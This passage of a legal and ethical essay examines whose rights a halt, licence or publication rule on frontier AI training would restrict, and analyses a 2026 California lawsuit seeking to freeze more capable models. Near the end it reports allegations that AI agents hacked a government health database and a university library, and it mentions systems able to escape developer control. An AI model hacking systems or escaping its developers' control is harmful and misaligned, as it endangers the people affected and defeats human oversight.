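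American law comes close to reversing this order, because a developer's best legal argument is against the publication rule, which restricts it least. The developer can challenge that rule as compelled speech, and a court might apply a demanding test. To challenge a halt on training, it would mostly have to rely on its freedom to do business, which gets only rational basis review. Mark and Scher conclude that AI regulation will not raise a problem of substantive due process, the doctrine that protects some liberties even when the government follows fair procedures.

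The university laboratory has a slightly stronger claim than the company because its scholars came to do research and can usually publish what they find. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic AI research under the First Amendment, and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. But that protection covers publishing findings more clearly than using a data centre, so even a university could not count on it to block a halt on training.

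The design of a licence also affects how much the researcher loses. Mark and Scher point to nuclear power, where a plant needs separate permission to be built and to operate. If an AI regulator approved training and release separately, it could keep a worrying model off the market while letting scientists study it.

### Why the holder might not matter

If the danger is great enough, the ratings in the table may not matter. No individual has a right to expose other people to a grave risk of death without their consent. If a very large training run would create such a risk, no researcher or shareholder has a right to start one, so a company cannot derive that right from them. A company with rights of its own could hardly have more freedom to endanger people than a person has. On this argument, the state may stop the run whichever theory of corporate rights is true.

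The argument can cover only some kinds of risk, because people constantly impose small risks on one another. Robert Nozick, who defended strong individual rights, admitted in 1974 that risky acts pose a serious problem for such rights. A right against every risk would forbid driving, since any driver might kill a pedestrian. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly passes this test, because nearly everyone travels by road or buys goods transported by road.

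A dangerous training run is harder to fit into such a system. Suppose a run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, about the number that occur in 8 billion miles of driving on American roads, which is how far 600,000 typical drivers go in a year. One organisation would impose all of that risk, mostly on people with no say in the decision. The run might still be acceptable if the model was likely to save many more lives and its benefits reached the people at risk, but the developer should not be the only one to decide whether those conditions are met.

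This argument is most convincing for a licence, which stops a run only if the developer can't show that the run is safe. It has little bearing on the publication rule, because a developer that objects to publishing its framework is claiming a freedom to stay silent, not to endanger anyone. A halt would stop even runs that endanger nobody, so its supporters would also have to show that regulators cannot yet tell safe runs from dangerous ones, or that a safe run would help someone else carry out a dangerous one.

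### What still depends on the holder

The argument also assumes that the run is dangerous, which is usually what the two sides dispute. Who holds the right then affects who has to prove what. A company that relies only on its freedom to do business must rule out every legitimate reason for the law. If the state restricts what researchers may publish, it has to produce evidence. When nobody can measure a risk well, whoever has the burden of proof will often lose. In moral argument too, the evidence needed depends on whose freedom is at stake. Someone who thinks a halt costs investors some profit could support it on reasonable suspicion, while someone who thinks it closes a field of inquiry should ask for stronger evidence.

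Who holds the right also determines who may sue. John McDonald, a Black businessman and the sole owner of a company, alleged that Domino's Pizza had broken its contracts with the company because of his race. In *Domino's Pizza v. McDonald* (2006), the Supreme Court held that he could not sue under the federal law against racial discrimination in contracts, because the contracts belonged to his company. A shareholder in an AI developer would face a similar obstacle if a regulator refused the company a licence and the shares fell. A researcher could sue in their own name over a halt, but would have to show that the law, not the employer's choice of projects, had stopped the work.

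The right to a hearing depends on the kind of rule as well as on the claimant. In 1915 the Supreme Court held that Colorado could raise the taxable value of all property in Denver without hearing each owner, because it is impractical to give everyone a direct voice in a rule that affects so many people. A halt enacted by a legislature would likewise require no individual hearings. But someone who already holds a licence can be entitled to a hearing before the state suspends it. In 1971 the Court held that Georgia could not suspend a clergyman's driving licence after an accident without first considering whether he was likely to be liable. Mark and Scher therefore advise regulators to specify what entitlement a laboratory has to develop a model, and when that entitlement begins.

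Even then, the right to a hearing would belong to the company that held the licence. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government stopped paying for care at a nursing home that it said fell short of federal standards. The Supreme Court held that the patients, who might have to move, had no right to a hearing because the decision affected them only indirectly. A court could treat a developer's researchers the same way. A fair licensing law would let them submit evidence anyway, particularly if they disagreed with their employer about the risk.

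Governments mostly compensate people for lost property, so the money may go to those with weaker claims. When Kansas banned the manufacture of alcohol in the 1880s, Peter Mugler's brewery fell in value from $10,000 to $2,500. The Supreme Court held in 1887 that the state owed him nothing, because it had only stopped him from using his property in a way the legislature considered harmful. A developer would probably not be owed compensation for a halt either, especially since its data centres could still run existing models. Germany did compensate nuclear companies for some of their investments, and a state could reasonably do the same for a developer that had built a facility in reliance on a licence. The money would benefit shareholders, who may own many other companies. A researcher whose field had closed would normally get nothing, despite having the stronger moral claim against the halt.

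### Whether companies should face stricter rules than individuals

Even if companies have weaker claims than people do, that alone doesn't justify holding them to stricter safety standards. A weaker claim makes a restriction easier to justify, but the state still needs a reason to treat equally dangerous projects differently. The same model would be just as dangerous if a billionaire trained it alone instead of a company, and neither could pay for a catastrophe.

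A rule for corporations alone would also be easy to evade. Massachusetts long restricted corporations from dealing in land, so investors pooled their money in trusts that worked much like corporations. AI developers could evade a halt that applied only to corporations by reorganising as trusts or partnerships, or by finding a rich individual to own the chips. The cost or the loss of limited liability would deter some developers, but those most determined to continue might well accept both.

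Developers find it harder to avoid a rule that depends on the activity than one that depends on who carries it out. SB 53 adds the computing power used for later fine-tuning to that used in the original run, so a developer cannot avoid the rule by renaming the last part of training. Its revenue threshold is easier to avoid. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold nothing does not count as a large developer, however powerful its model, so it need not publish a framework. Sparing small firms some paperwork is sensible, but a licence or a halt should apply to any large enough training run, whoever the developer is.

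The case for treating companies differently is stronger when the state inspects them. Unlike a person, a company has no privilege against self-incrimination, and its claim to privacy is weaker than a person's claim at home. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because individuals also have to report some accidents. In 1971 the Supreme Court let California require drivers to stop after a collision and give their names, even though this might help to convict them. The state could therefore set one safety standard for everyone and demand more extensive records from companies.

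### The suit to stop frontier development

A court may have to consider a halt before any legislature adopts one. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they want an order barring these companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on that date. They also want to stop the companies from letting AI systems conduct or direct research on more capable ones without human direction. The orders would not bind developers outside the suit, such as Amazon or DeepSeek.

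Florida has asked for something closer to a licence. In September, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). The request also covers OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. It was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards in place (Reuters, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

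The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. A plaintiff can use it to enforce other laws by arguing that a company gained business from breaking them. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful. Three are deploying systems that hack other people's computers, systems that can escape their developers' control, and systems that pose catastrophic risks. The other two are developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The nonprofits also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of the community.

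The claim about hacking is the easiest to fit into this law, because breaking into computers is already illegal. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents got into an Australian government health database without permission and tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico. But an order against hacking would be much narrower than the order the nonprofits want, which would cover a more capable model even if it never attacked anything. No California statute forbids developing artificial general intelligence, so the broader order depends on the court finding that development itself is unfair or a nuisance. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of safety problems substantial but the case for this order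 much harder to make.

Much of that evidence comes from the companies. According to the complaint, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophe could do so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. The complaint also quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". That estimate covers the whole future of AI, not the risk the next model would add. To justify stopping that model, the nonprofits would have to show how its added capability contributes to the general danger.

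They must also show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, California has let private plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with potential harms from AI. This could be enough, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna on the basis that the association's staff had spent time responding to one of Aetna's policies, apart from any work on the lawsuit. A private plaintiff who alleges a public nuisance must usually also show a special injury. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are sceptical about suits to prevent an AI disaster.

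California's attorney general does not have this problem, because public officials can bring both kinds of claim without having lost anything. His suit against OpenAI, filed four days after the nonprofits', also accuses the company of making deceptive statements about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A judge could rule for the state on that accusation without deciding whether anyone may build a more capable model.

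According to Bot Mutiny, by 13 November none of the defendants had filed a response to the nonprofits and the court had not ruled. The companies' simplest defence would be that existing law doesn't forbid training a more capable model. The nonprofits have to persuade a judge that it does, so the companies need only a liberty, in Wesley Hohfeld's terms, and not a constitutional right. An individual could use the same defence, so it doesn't depend on any theory of corporate rights.

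The companies might also argue that SB 53 already sets the rules for frontier models and does not forbid training them, but *Cel-Tech* (1999) weakens that argument. In that case, the California Supreme Court held that a statute blocks an unfair competition claim only if it actually bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct, and SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework does not clearly permit every training run. The companies could more plausibly ask the judge to leave such a large policy question to the legislature.

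A free speech defence would be more useful against the ban on deployment than against the ban on development, because a deployment ban would keep users from receiving what a new model writes. Courts are still working out how far such a defence extends. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan his attack has argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

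The companies could also object that the nonprofits are using warnings from the companies' own executives against them. The First Amendment doesn't prevent this, since courts regularly treat what people said as evidence of what they knew. But if frank estimates of risk help to shut a company down, executives may stop giving them, and the public would know less about the danger. A judge could reduce this problem by relying more on incidents and test results than on interviews.

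The companies have a better objection under due process, because the order's wording is vague. A new model might be better than its predecessor at programming and worse at translation, and the companies could not tell from the phrase "more capable" whether training it would be contempt of court. The nonprofits could fix this by naming particular tests or a limit on computing power. The companies would have a weak claim to compensation, because a court that found their work to be a nuisance would be holding that they never had a right to do it.

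Some of the defendants might benefit from a binding order. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed on 29 September, calls for companies to commission outside safety checks but has no penalties, according to EconoTimes. Companies that voluntarily slow down together also take a legal risk. Some AI users have sued four of the developers, claiming that they broke competition law by publicly agreeing to slow down, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. A court order would give the companies a much better defense against that claim than a voluntary agreement does.

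The companies' researchers have the strongest moral claim against a halt, but they might not benefit, because they are not parties to the nonprofits' suit and their employers could accept a settlement that ended their work. California law lets people with a direct interest in a case ask to join it, so researchers who opposed the order could try to argue against it themselves. Researchers who thought the next model too dangerous to build could ask to be heard in support of the order.
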